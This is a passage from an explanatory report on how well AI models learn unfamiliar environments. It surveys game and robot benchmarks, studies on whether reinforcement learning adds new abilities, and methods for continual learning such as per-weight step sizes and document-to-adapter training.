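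James, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, describes another private test of the same model, a dungeon that no model had completed before Opus 5 did. Opus 5 guessed that a crank rotated the entrance hall, so it turned the crank, walked east to check, and dropped the idea when nothing had changed. It then guessed that the crank opened a lock, and tested that too. Fable 5 had understood the same mechanism in two of three attempts but never finished the dungeon. Opus 5's success suggests a general improvement, because the dungeon is quite unlike a grid of coloured cells, but James had also adjusted the harness the night before, which could explain the success.

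ARC Prize's own test with Duke University provides evidence that success on familiar games doesn't carry over. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that outside researchers built harnesses with access to only three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and that ARC Prize then tried the harnesses on all the public games. On a variant of tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

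The harness played tr87 almost perfectly, though tr87 isn't one of the three games the researchers had. Unless they had seen it some other way, the harness succeeded on one new game and failed on another, which was also very hard for people. The Decoder instead describes the two as a known game and an unfamiliar one, and ARC Prize likewise concludes that harnesses work on games their designers have seen but not on others.

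The Duke harness also works mainly by improving memory, since it lets the model run Python code to search and process the record of its past moves. The result on tr87 therefore supports the memory explanation at least as much as it supports ARC Prize's warning about hand-built strategies. It also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and use the controls, so neither of those held it back.

Tufa Labs, which won the public contest's first milestone prize in June, found that its small open model played better without specially made tools, according to ARC Prize. The team credited its progress to better base models and to letting the model see the game as an image. The progress apparently didn't come from the team's own knowledge of the games, though practice that developers gave the base models could still have contributed.

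Training on similar games can be fair. The people who tried ARC-AGI-3 also had years of experience with games and gadgets, and Dubey and colleagues showed how much such experience helps. How general a model's ability to learn is depends on how different a new environment can be before the practice stops helping.

### Tests with different rules

A player can win a game without understanding it well, as Opus 4.7 did on one level of ka59. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, designed AutumnBench to measure that understanding more directly. Its 43 small grid worlds include imitations of plant growth and sandcastle building. A player first explores a world for as long as it likes, with no goal and no reward, and then has to do one of three tasks. The three-button box would give tasks like these:

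- Somebody tapes over the lamp during part of a session, and the player has to choose its correct final state from several options.
- The builder swaps two wires partway through, and the player has to say when the rules changed.
- The player has to bring the box into a particular state, such as having the lamp lit.

The researchers tested 517 people and five models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. People did better than the models in every world and on every kind of task. However, the "human" score is the 80th percentile of 20 people's attempts at each problem, while each model had only one attempt. The models were therefore compared with a very good player rather than an average one. On a problem marked only right or wrong, the human score is perfect even if just five of the 20 people solve it.

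People and models explored the worlds differently. People used about an eighth of their actions to restart the world and another eighth to wait and watch. Every model used less than 7% of its actions on the two combined, and Claude never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a restart, people often repeated much of what they had just done, as a scientist might repeat an experiment with one change, but the models did this far less. The models also tended to keep applying the old rules during the test, even after noticing evidence against them.

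*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models and 106 people on simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam. A language model wrote these versions, and people then helped correct them. Each human participant played ten games for two minutes each. The models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got a description of each game and could keep notes, and the game paused every second while they chose their next actions.

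The best model scored 8.5% of the human median, but that figure is easy to misread. It is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together instead of adding them, and the researchers counted any score below 1% as 1%. A model that matched people on half the games and failed completely on the other half would score

$$\sqrt{100 \times 1} = 10$$

The models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games and usually scored between 10% and 30% of the human median on the rest, though they beat the typical person on a few easy ones. Slow reactions probably hurt them in fast games, since they could see the screen at most once a second. But they did worst on games that required memory, planning or figuring out how the game works.

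These models lacked the general ability that a near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score might suggest, but none of them had such a score. They all came out before the large improvements of July and September, so the two studies give a good baseline for 2025 and early 2026 but can't show whether the later improvements extend to other games. If GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its memory settings, still failed a third of the games in AI GameStore, practice would become a much better explanation for its score.

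### Long commercial games

Newer models have finished some games that take many hours. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, and Strands Agents mentions that Anthropic reported the same of Fable 5. Many children also finish the game. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the much shorter ARC-AGI-3 games, but its completion of FireRed suggests that the low score didn't come from a general inability to plan or persist.

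Pokémon isn't a novel environment for a language model, however, because players have written detailed guides to almost every part of it. A model that knows from its training where to go next still has to track its progress, but it has much less to discover. Even so, this knowledge doesn't guarantee success. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that lets a model save memories, write reusable skills and revise its own instructions. The system started Pokémon Red and Emerald with no saved memories or tools made for the games, and reached early to middle milestones.

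Slay the Spire 2 is a better test because it came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ends. OpenAI reports that the model beat a randomised daily challenge in this card game, so it can't have memorised the solution, though it could have used what people had written about the first Slay the Spire. These successes are evidence that models have become better at handling long tasks in general. They are weaker evidence about learning, because they don't show how many attempts a model needs compared with a person new to the game.

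### Controlling a robot

Artificial Analysis (2026) ran a test about as different from coloured grids as any current test. It gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot and set them ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then had to do the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

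*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 scored episodes, the best result of nine models. It succeeded every time at the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks. All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages. But none got any laundry into the washing machine, a task most adults could do at the first attempt. In 90 dishwasher trials, the models placed only five dishes in the rack. Grasping was the main problem. Every time a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms instead of gripping it.

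With memory settings, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored about 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. On the robot tasks, which give partial credit, GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0. Such a large improvement on such a different test suggests that the newer model is better at learning in general. But robotics had become a popular way to show off GPT-6 Astra by then, so OpenAI could also have trained the newer model for it.

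The older model's skill with robots is harder to explain that way, because it seems to have surprised the field. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes GPT-6 Astra painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm after several tries. It also reports that Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of specialised robot models. OpenAI had advertised the model's skill with computers and 3D design, not robots. But Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra led because many of the tasks reward general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number. It struggled with precise movements, such as putting tubes into a rack. Much of its advantage may therefore have come from existing knowledge rather than from quickly learning how the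 robot behaved.

These results also depend on how a model connects to the robot. Anthropic found in July that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could do real tasks when they supervised a pre-trained controller. In the humanoid test, a separate controller kept the robot balanced. Laurente-Ticong describes another experiment, in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms. As with the memory settings, the model stayed the same, but it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 with software that let it send several commands at once and adjust the speed. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

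Longer jobs are still much harder. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports a test called Robots' Last Exam, published on 28 November 2026, in which nine models tried 16 complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops and laboratories. With free-floating grippers, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one. When the models had to control a simulated robot with a real robot's body and limits, they completed none, though Fable 5.2 managed 46 of 80 separate short tasks. These failures show that skill at the ARC games doesn't yet carry over to ordinary physical work. They don't show that the models learned nothing about the robot, because small errors add up over a long job.

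### What the games leave out

ARC Prize doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score makes it a general AI. It points out that the games have deterministic rules, closed goals and a narrow format.

When rules are deterministic, a player needs to try an action only once in a given state to learn what it does there, because the result is always the same. At the three-button box, pressing the right button once while the lamp is lit shows what it does. If the button were worn and worked only 70% of the time, two presses in a row would both fail in 9% of cases, and a player might wrongly conclude that the button does nothing. But randomness doesn't always make a test harder for models. In AutumnBench, the five models did significantly better in the 17 worlds with random events than in the others, while people did equally well in both.

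A closed goal may help a model more, because the end of each level shows whether the player has guessed the goal correctly. A new employee, by contrast, may not find out for months whether a project was worth doing. The narrow format also means a model never has to decide what to look at or which of countless possible actions to consider.

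## Does learning by trial and error close the gap?

After pretraining, developers train a language model by trial and error. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The model's own outputs now affect what it learns, so it no longer only imitates human text. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using the ones it got from text, and they were still publishing evidence on both sides in autumn 2026.

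### How a model practises

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs problems that software can mark, such as mathematics with a known answer or programs with tests. In a common version called GRPO, one step of training goes like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say eight. They differ because software draws each token at random.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
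3. The software compares each reward *r* with the average reward of the group, r̄, and divides by the group's standard deviation σ. The result is the answer's advantage:

$$A = \frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

4. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely, and the tokens of the others less likely.

If two of the eight answers are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is about 2.6, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. Because nobody shows the model a solution, it could in principle find one that no person would have written.

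If all eight answers are wrong, however, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model therefore learns nothing from the problems that could extend its abilities most. Even if a model solves a problem once in 100 tries, only about one in 13 groups of eight answers will contain a correct one.

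The feedback is also sparse. Patel notes that a model gets roughly one bit of information from an attempt that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. The reward doesn't show which step went wrong. A mouse in a maze, by contrast, can learn something at every junction, whether or not it finds water.

### More reliable or more able?

To distinguish new abilities from more reliable use of existing ones, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. Talkie's programming test used this measure with 100 tries. With 256 tries, a model that solves a problem only 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once.

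Suppose training raises the model's success rate on that problem to 90%. The model is now much more likely to solve it on the first try, but it could already sometimes solve it before the training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared how models did on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures before and after trial-and-error training. The trained models did better on the first try, but the "base" models, which had not had this training, overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 tries. In another experiment, the first-try score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the score over 256 tries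 fell.

An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen at once:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average score, 1 try | Average score, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has strengthened an approach that works for A and crowded out a rare one that works for B.

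With hundreds of tries, a model could also get some answers right by guessing. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. They saw the same overall pattern in programming, where a guess would hardly ever pass all the tests. Their evidence that a base model would readily have written the trained model's solutions is weaker, because it comes from only two problems.

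In these experiments, practice didn't extend what a model could solve, but distillation did, which means training a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one. Distillation is imitation, so the result is awkward for Sutton's view.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a small model. After training, the model solved 29 school mathematics problems that the base model had got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. When the base model could sample different answers, it solved every one of the 29 within 64 tries. But 23.5% of its individual tries succeeded, so these problems were not very hard for it to begin with. In the same paper, longer training produced a real but modest improvement in reasoning and a much larger one in formatting.

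In October, *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) made a broader comparison, between 20 trained models and the models they started from. Every such test limits how many tokens a model may write, so a model can improve just by finishing within the limit. Yang split the gains on physics and mathematics into finishing more often, answering correctly more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model couldn't.

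Under tight token limits, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Yang selected problems on which training had helped at a limit of about 4,000 tokens. When the starting models could write 64,000 tokens, their success rate on these problems rose from 44% to 80%, above the trained models' 68%. When the limit was high enough from the start, most of the gain came from solving problems more reliably, and newly solved problems never added more than 2.1 percentage points.

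Yang counted a problem as out of reach if the starting model finished eight tries and failed them all. But a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail all eight tries 43% of the time, so this test can easily miss an existing ability. Yang corrected for such luck by subtracting the cases in which only the starting model succeeded. Yang also rechecked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only about five of those successes (3.5%) held up. However, all 20 starting models had already learned to reason at length, so the study doesn't measure how much practice adds to a model that hasn't.

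Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the choices that make a trained model better. They had a base model answer 120 competition problems, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. On the first try, the base model scored 10.0%, the trained model 19.3%, and the combination 18.4%. Just making the base model start with the word "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain.

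Although 4% is a small share, it amounts to roughly 250 choices in the combination's average answer of about 6,200 tokens. Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that makes a base model's likely answers even likelier without training, and it recovered none of the gain on these problems. So the trained model's choices did more than make the base model's usual answers more consistent. The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 tries, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, which suggests that a model can become more accurate without losing so much variety.

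### When practice does add something

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL, a 2025 study that continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the study found behaviour that the base model didn't produce even with extensive sampling. Yang later tested a successor, ProRL v2, at the token limit used in its training. Its entire gain on physics came from finishing within that limit. This is a reason for caution about ProRL, but Yang tested only physics and mathematics, and longer training might add more in other areas.

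*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how practice could produce new abilities from old ones. If a model gets each step right 60% of the time and the steps are independent, it solves a 20-step problem with probability 0.6<sup>20</sup>, or about once in 27,000 tries, so it would almost never succeed within 256 tries. But it solves two-step problems 36% of the time, so it can practise on those. If this raises its success on each step to 95%, it will solve the 20-step problem on the first try 36% of the time. In practice that is a new ability, even though the model could already do every step.

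This doesn't always work, because combining steps can be a separate skill. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small language models on artificial tasks made of simple parts. Some could do every part reliably but still failed to learn the whole task, because they never produced a complete solution for training to reinforce. After they were given a modest number of examples of complete solutions, reinforcement learning improved them substantially.

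Cai and colleagues used the same idea on real mathematics problems. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 tries, gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then let it practise. Across five models, the average score over 256 tries rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Trial and error alone can't explain the gain, because the teacher's solutions gave the models their first examples of what worked.

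The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models partway through pretraining, and their scores rose for both one try and 32 tries. When the models first trained on worked examples, reinforcement learning mainly improved the one-try score. But the rise at 32 tries is fairly weak evidence that the models learned to solve new problems, since a model that succeeds once in 100 tries would still fail all 32 about 72% of the time.

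On this evidence, practice strengthens what a model already does at least occasionally, and usually adds little beyond that. But as a model improves, it may occasionally succeed at harder tasks, and practice can then strengthen those too. It is still unclear how far this can go without new examples from outside. The experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, and companies generally don't release the base versions of their strongest models, so outsiders can't make the same comparison on those models.

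### Learning to try things

A mathematics problem contains all the information needed to solve it, but a model facing the three-button box has to press buttons to get that information. Language models have often chosen poorly what to test, even when they drew conclusions from the results as well as people did.

Whether practice can fix this depends on what the model practises on. If it trains on one box that is always wired the same way, it will learn to press left and right in turn, and testing the buttons will gain it nothing. If the builder shuffles the three buttons' functions before every session, pressing left and right in turn works in only one of the six possible arrangements. The model can then do well across sessions only if it finds out which arrangement it has each time.

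A test press may bring no coin, but GRPO gives the same advantage to every action in an attempt. If attempts that begin with a few tests bring more coins overall, training makes testing more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate exploration or reward it separately, but the builder has to supply enough variety that the model can't succeed by memorising an answer.

Paprika, a training method from 2025, applied this idea to language models. A small Llama model played text games that require gathering information, such as twenty questions, Mastermind and Battleship, and was then trained to favour its more successful attempts. The model also improved at kinds of game left out of its training, which suggests that a model can learn something general about asking useful questions. But the instructions described what each game was about, so the test was easier than finding out what an unknown box is for.

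### Who builds the playground?

Paprika's developers chose the games. When Patel set out Sutton's case as strongly as he could, he described the environments used for reinforcement learning as "human furnished playgrounds" that teach skills people have prescribed. Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder at Oak Lab, makes a similar point about self-driving cars in Sequoia Capital's podcast. Engineers build a simulator, then correct it when cars trained in it go wrong on real roads. Javed asks why the car can't make those corrections itself. Before a drone could practise finding its way by echoes, like a bat, an expert would have to understand echolocation well enough to simulate it.

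This is a good argument about cost and coverage, since people can't build a training environment for every job, but it is weaker as an argument that a model trained in one learns only what people know. People invented the rules of Go, but those rules don't include strategies for playing well, just as a program that checks mathematical proofs doesn't contain the proofs.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose to close the gap with agents that learn throughout a long life, act on the world directly as well as through conversation, get their rewards from real consequences, and plan by predicting those consequences. David Silver, a former student of Sutton's, played a central role in AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind.

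The proposal about rewards would change current practice most. Companies often train a model on people's judgements of its answers. If an expert judges cake recipes only by reading them, the model can't discover a better recipe that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton would instead have someone bake the cake and report how it tasted. A health assistant could get its reward from a user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. Users would still choose the goal, and their feedback would adjust how the system combines these measurements, so a little human data could direct a lot of independent learning.

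They also think that a system trained only on human reasoning inherits human mistakes. A system trained on the reasoning of 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in religious terms. To get past such ideas, it would have to make predictions, run experiments and revise its explanations, as scientists did.

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning with a proof checker. This supports the view that experience can far outgrow human data, but it also supports Patel's view that imitation gives reinforcement learning a useful start. A proof checker can respond immediately and as often as needed, whereas a tutor might wait months for one exam result. Silver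 and Sutton don't show how an agent could learn quickly enough from such slow rewards.

Both authors have since started companies. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, and had hired several of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues by September. The article describes the company's funding, staff and plans, but no working system.

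Sutton left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's company, to start Oak Lab. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, Oak Lab aims to build an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. In the Sequoia podcast, Javed said that running a trillion-weight model on so little power would be impossible with current technology but might be possible in five to ten years. Sutton said they had "a vision and inklings" of how to do the necessary steps.

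### Learning without human examples

Researchers have built systems that learn with little or no human data. Four of them show what the designers supplied instead of human examples and how far the results generalized.

| System | What the designers supplied | How widely it generalised |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The exact rules of a game, and a method for searching ahead | The method worked for chess, shogi and Go, but each trained network played only one of them |
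| DreamerV3 | An environment to practise in, and a reward for each task | The same settings worked on more than 150 tasks, but it started again for each one |
| Adaptive Agent | A simulated 3D world with a vast range of tasks | It learned new tasks within minutes, but only in that world |
| CompressARC | A network design suited to coloured-grid puzzles | It solved some puzzles with no other training, but started again for each one |

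AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and, as Silver and Sutton note, discovered strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. A language model can get stuck on hard problems because it has no successful attempts to reinforce. AlphaZero avoided this problem because one side wins every game of Go, even when both play at random, and its opponent improved at the same rate as it did. Few real tasks have these properties. Silver and Sutton accept that systems of this kind didn't move from simulators, where rewards are precisely defined, to the real world.

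DreamerV3 learns a world model from its own actions, without being given the rules, and then practises mostly inside that model's predictions. This is close to what Javed wants, a simulator that the agent builds and corrects on its own. DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft, a task with many steps, without examples of human play. But its designers rewarded it for each of 12 milestones on the way, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe, so people had supplied an outline of the steps.

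MuZero, another DeepMind program that Silver worked on, learned its own model of board games and Atari games and planned by searching ahead with it. So Sutton went too far when he said in the Sequoia podcast that the field had no examples of a system that learns a model and then plans with it. Javed immediately narrowed this to the much more plausible claim that no such system discovers its own abstractions, such as the idea of taking a flight to another city instead of predicting every movement on the way.

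DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, from 2023, is the closest of the four to a general learner of new environments. DeepMind trained it by reinforcement learning on a huge variety of tasks with different rules. Afterwards, with its weights fixed, it could explore an unfamiliar task, work out the rules and improve over a few attempts, about as quickly as people did. So a system can learn how to learn by trial and error, without imitating a learner or reading about one. But every task took place in the same simulated world, with the same controls and physics.

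CompressARC (2025) trains a small network from random weights on each ARC puzzle alone, without reinforcement learning. It searches for the shortest description that reproduces the grids it is given, then uses that description to fill in the missing answer. With about 76,000 weights and roughly 20 minutes per puzzle, it solved about 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Its designers built in some helpful assumptions, such as that a rule should normally still work if the colours are swapped or the grid is turned. Some small or cheap language models, which are trained on human text, now score above 90% on ARC-AGI-1, although on a different set of puzzles.

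## Do models keep what they learn, and what would change if they did?

When a mouse learns a maze, its brain changes, and the next night it can use what it learned. GPT-6 Astra worked out nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games, but its weights did not change.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of how agents improve at professional work, describes one step of lasting learning as

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

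where θ is the weights, s is whatever the harness keeps from one task to the next, e is the new experience and U is the rule for updating. In most products today, only s changes. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that a model with frozen weights and a temporary context is not a continual learner, because nothing lasts. A frozen model that saves useful notes is a less clear case, and much of the disagreement is about how far notes can take it.

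### Where a lasting change can go

| Place | Example at the three-button box | What it does well | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model comes to expect a coin only when the lamp is lit | Changes how the model understands everything it reads | An update can damage other abilities, and people can't easily read or undo it |
| Context | The transcript of every press | Holds exact details as soon as they appear | Has limited room, and normally disappears after the session |
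| External memory | A saved note about the lamp | Holds any amount of text, which people can read and delete | Helps only if the right note comes back at the right time |
| Harness | A rule to test every button before doing anything else | Makes the model follow a procedure every time | Doesn't change what the model can understand |
| Tools | A program that presses left, then right | Repeats a skill exactly | A faulty tool spoils every later task that uses it |

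The leading companies mostly use the last four. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run software, can save notes and instructions for later tasks. Claude Code keeps project notes in a text file that several copies of the model can share.

Cursor, which makes programming software, also changes its models' weights. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, Javed counts its Tab and Composer models as real examples of continual learning because Cursor updates them with customer data, Composer as often as every five hours. But each update combines the experience of thousands of people or more. Javed would like to teach his own copy something specific without competing with 100,000 other users over what the shared model should learn.

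### Why updating the weights is hard

Cursor uses large batches because learning from one example at a time can ruin what a network already knows. A very small network shows how. Suppose it predicts the number of coins that the right button releases when the lamp is lit:

$$\hat y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Here x₁ is 1 if somebody presses the button, and x₂ is 1 if the box has a red sticker. The network has practised on a plain box, where the press releases one coin, so w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. It then meets a box with a sticker, where the same press releases nothing. The standard update is

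$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,(y - \hat y)\,x_i$$

where y is the actual number of coins. The network predicted 1 and the answer was 0, so with α = 0.5 both weights fall by 0.5. It now correctly predicts 0 coins for the new box. But it predicts half a coin for the plain box, although nothing about that box has changed.

This is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers have known about since 1989. Each weight in a large network contributes to many predictions, so the damage can spread widely. During pretraining, other examples soon correct the damage, but a deployed model may see only one kind of task for weeks.

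Sutton says in the podcast that forgetting is "totally curable". The first part of his cure is to give every weight its own step size. With α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1, the weights in the example become 1 and −1, and the network gets both boxes right. It is hard to know which weights to protect, so Sutton wants the network to learn the step sizes as it trains, with most of them ending up tiny. Javed says the method can't be added to an existing language model, because a network has to learn its step sizes from the beginning, along with everything else.

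A network that has trained for a long time can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. According to Sutton, random starting weights give a network a variety of half-useful features, which training gradually uses up. Standard training can't easily replace this variety because it moves a weight only in a direction that already helps. Sutton, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues published a remedy called continual backpropagation in *Nature* in 2024. It trains the network in the usual way but keeps introducing a few units with new random weights, and further training strengthens those that turn out to be useful. Sutton hopes to combine this with separate step sizes over the next couple of years, so his claim of a cure is still a prediction for large language models.

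Even a network that never forgot anything would need a way to select what to learn. A customer may accept a program without noticing a bug in it, and a good decision can turn out badly by chance. Training on such results can strengthen the wrong behaviour.

### Writing a document into the weights

Documents are a simpler case, because the model can at least be its own teacher. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to read a document and write a weight update for a language model in less than a second. The update is a LoRA adapter, a small addition to some of the model's weight matrices:

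$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together would contain 65,536 at rank 8, the size used in the main experiments. The original weights don't change, so a user can remove the adapter.

Training the second network, H, works like this:

1. The language model answers a question *x* with the document *c* in its context.
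2. H reads the document and produces an adapter.
3. The language model, with the adapter but without the document, predicts the answer to the same question.
4. Training adjusts H, and leaves the language model alone, to bring the two sets of probabilities closer together:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\ \|\ p_{\theta + H_\phi(c)}(y \mid x)\big)$$

KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and φ denotes H's weights. After training on a huge number of documents, H can produce adapters for new ones without further training.

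On a test with short passages, a small Gemma model with an adapter scored 82.5% as high as it did when the passage was in its context. On one set of longer documents it reached 86%, and each update took about 0.2 seconds. The older method, which trains the model separately on 25 generated questions about each document, took almost eight minutes and reached 75%.

This saves a lot of time and memory, but H learns to reproduce the answers the model gives with the document in its context. If the model can't understand a linear-algebra textbook, H will learn from its confused answers. The method therefore doesn't answer Byrnes's objection that models can't learn deep new subjects from their context. The question-answering tests also don't show whether updates from many documents would build on one another. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that an adapter makes the model assume every question is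 about the document.

In October 2026, *Internalizer* applied the idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. The researchers tested how well the model could recite documents of up to 4,096 tokens, correcting each mistake before the model predicted the next token. With adapters, it got 84.9% of the tokens right, about 22 percentage points more than without them. Reciting a document is weaker evidence of learning than using the information in it. The paper presents the system as a starting point for further training.

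### How much do agents improve with experience?

Many tests of memory give a model a long history and then ask questions about it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that this usually can't show whether the model gained a new ability during the test. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, dealt with this by running each system twice on the same tasks, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh every time. They measured learning as

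$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{without}}}$$

where r is the average reward. A gain of 100% means that experience took the system from its starting level to the maximum.

In one of the six kinds of task, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. Its tables have cryptic names, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. A system that remembers these quirks needs fewer searches and earns more reward. Halfway through, the researchers reorganise the database, so some of what the system has learned is no longer true.

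Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with its entire history in the context, compared with 18.2% when it kept notes instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history but only 8.6% with ACE, a system that maintains a list of lessons and cost more than three times as much to run. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than the dedicated memory systems. This was true for most of the systems, but Mem0, which retrieves selected memories, did as well as the full history with GPT-5.4. A common failure was forming a wrong belief early and keeping it despite feedback.

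These models predate the large improvements of summer 2026. *Continual Learning Exam*, from October, includes newer ones. It has 120 jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one job, an agent maintains an old chip design by finding out which bug fixes matter, diagnosing a faulty counter, adapting the fixes, checking their security and writing warnings for customers. Failing an assignment ends the job. The agents' weights stay fixed, but their notes carry over from job to job. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished 23.3% of the jobs, even with feedback and a second try.

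Those scores show how capable the agent is, but not how much it learned. Suppose an agent had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached and never improved. It would finish

$$0.75^5 \approx 24\%$$

of the jobs and pass about 46% of all the assignments, very close to the actual result. The later assignments are meant to be harder, so a steady pass rate could hide some learning, but completion rates alone can't reveal it.

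Neither test changed any weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight ways of updating one small model, Qwen3-8B. Some change the weights, and others change only the prompt. The best method depended on how the world changed.

When the model had to learn three unrelated subjects in turn, rewriting its prompt with a method called GEPA raised its finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared once the model moved on to biology. Self-distillation, which trains the model on new material while keeping it close to its previous version, was the only method that left the model at or above its starting score in all three subjects.

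The methods ranked differently when facts changed. The researchers used four monthly copies of Wikipedia to test whether the model could learn the facts that had changed and retain those that hadn't. On a scale from 0 to 1, self-distillation's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA learned the changed facts best, with a final score of 0.24, but its score on the unchanged facts also fell, from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same problem, best balanced learning and retention, although it improved by an average of only 1.6 percentage points on the changed facts.

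However, GRPO did badly at predicting from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise over the next 30 days. Share prices depend on so much else that GRPO could easily reward a bad prediction that happened to come true. Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years, but there was hardly any data left from those years to test it on.

A last experiment used chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A written playbook of lessons raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The small model's success rate rose from 0% to 40% after training on a stronger model's successful attempts, but it completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains. It learned by imitating another model, so this result doesn't show that it could have learned the same things from its own mistakes.

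The study concludes that changing the prompt isn't enough in most of these situations. The evidence is fairly good for small models, but Qwen3-8B ran without step-by-step reasoning, and a stronger model might write better notes and use them better.

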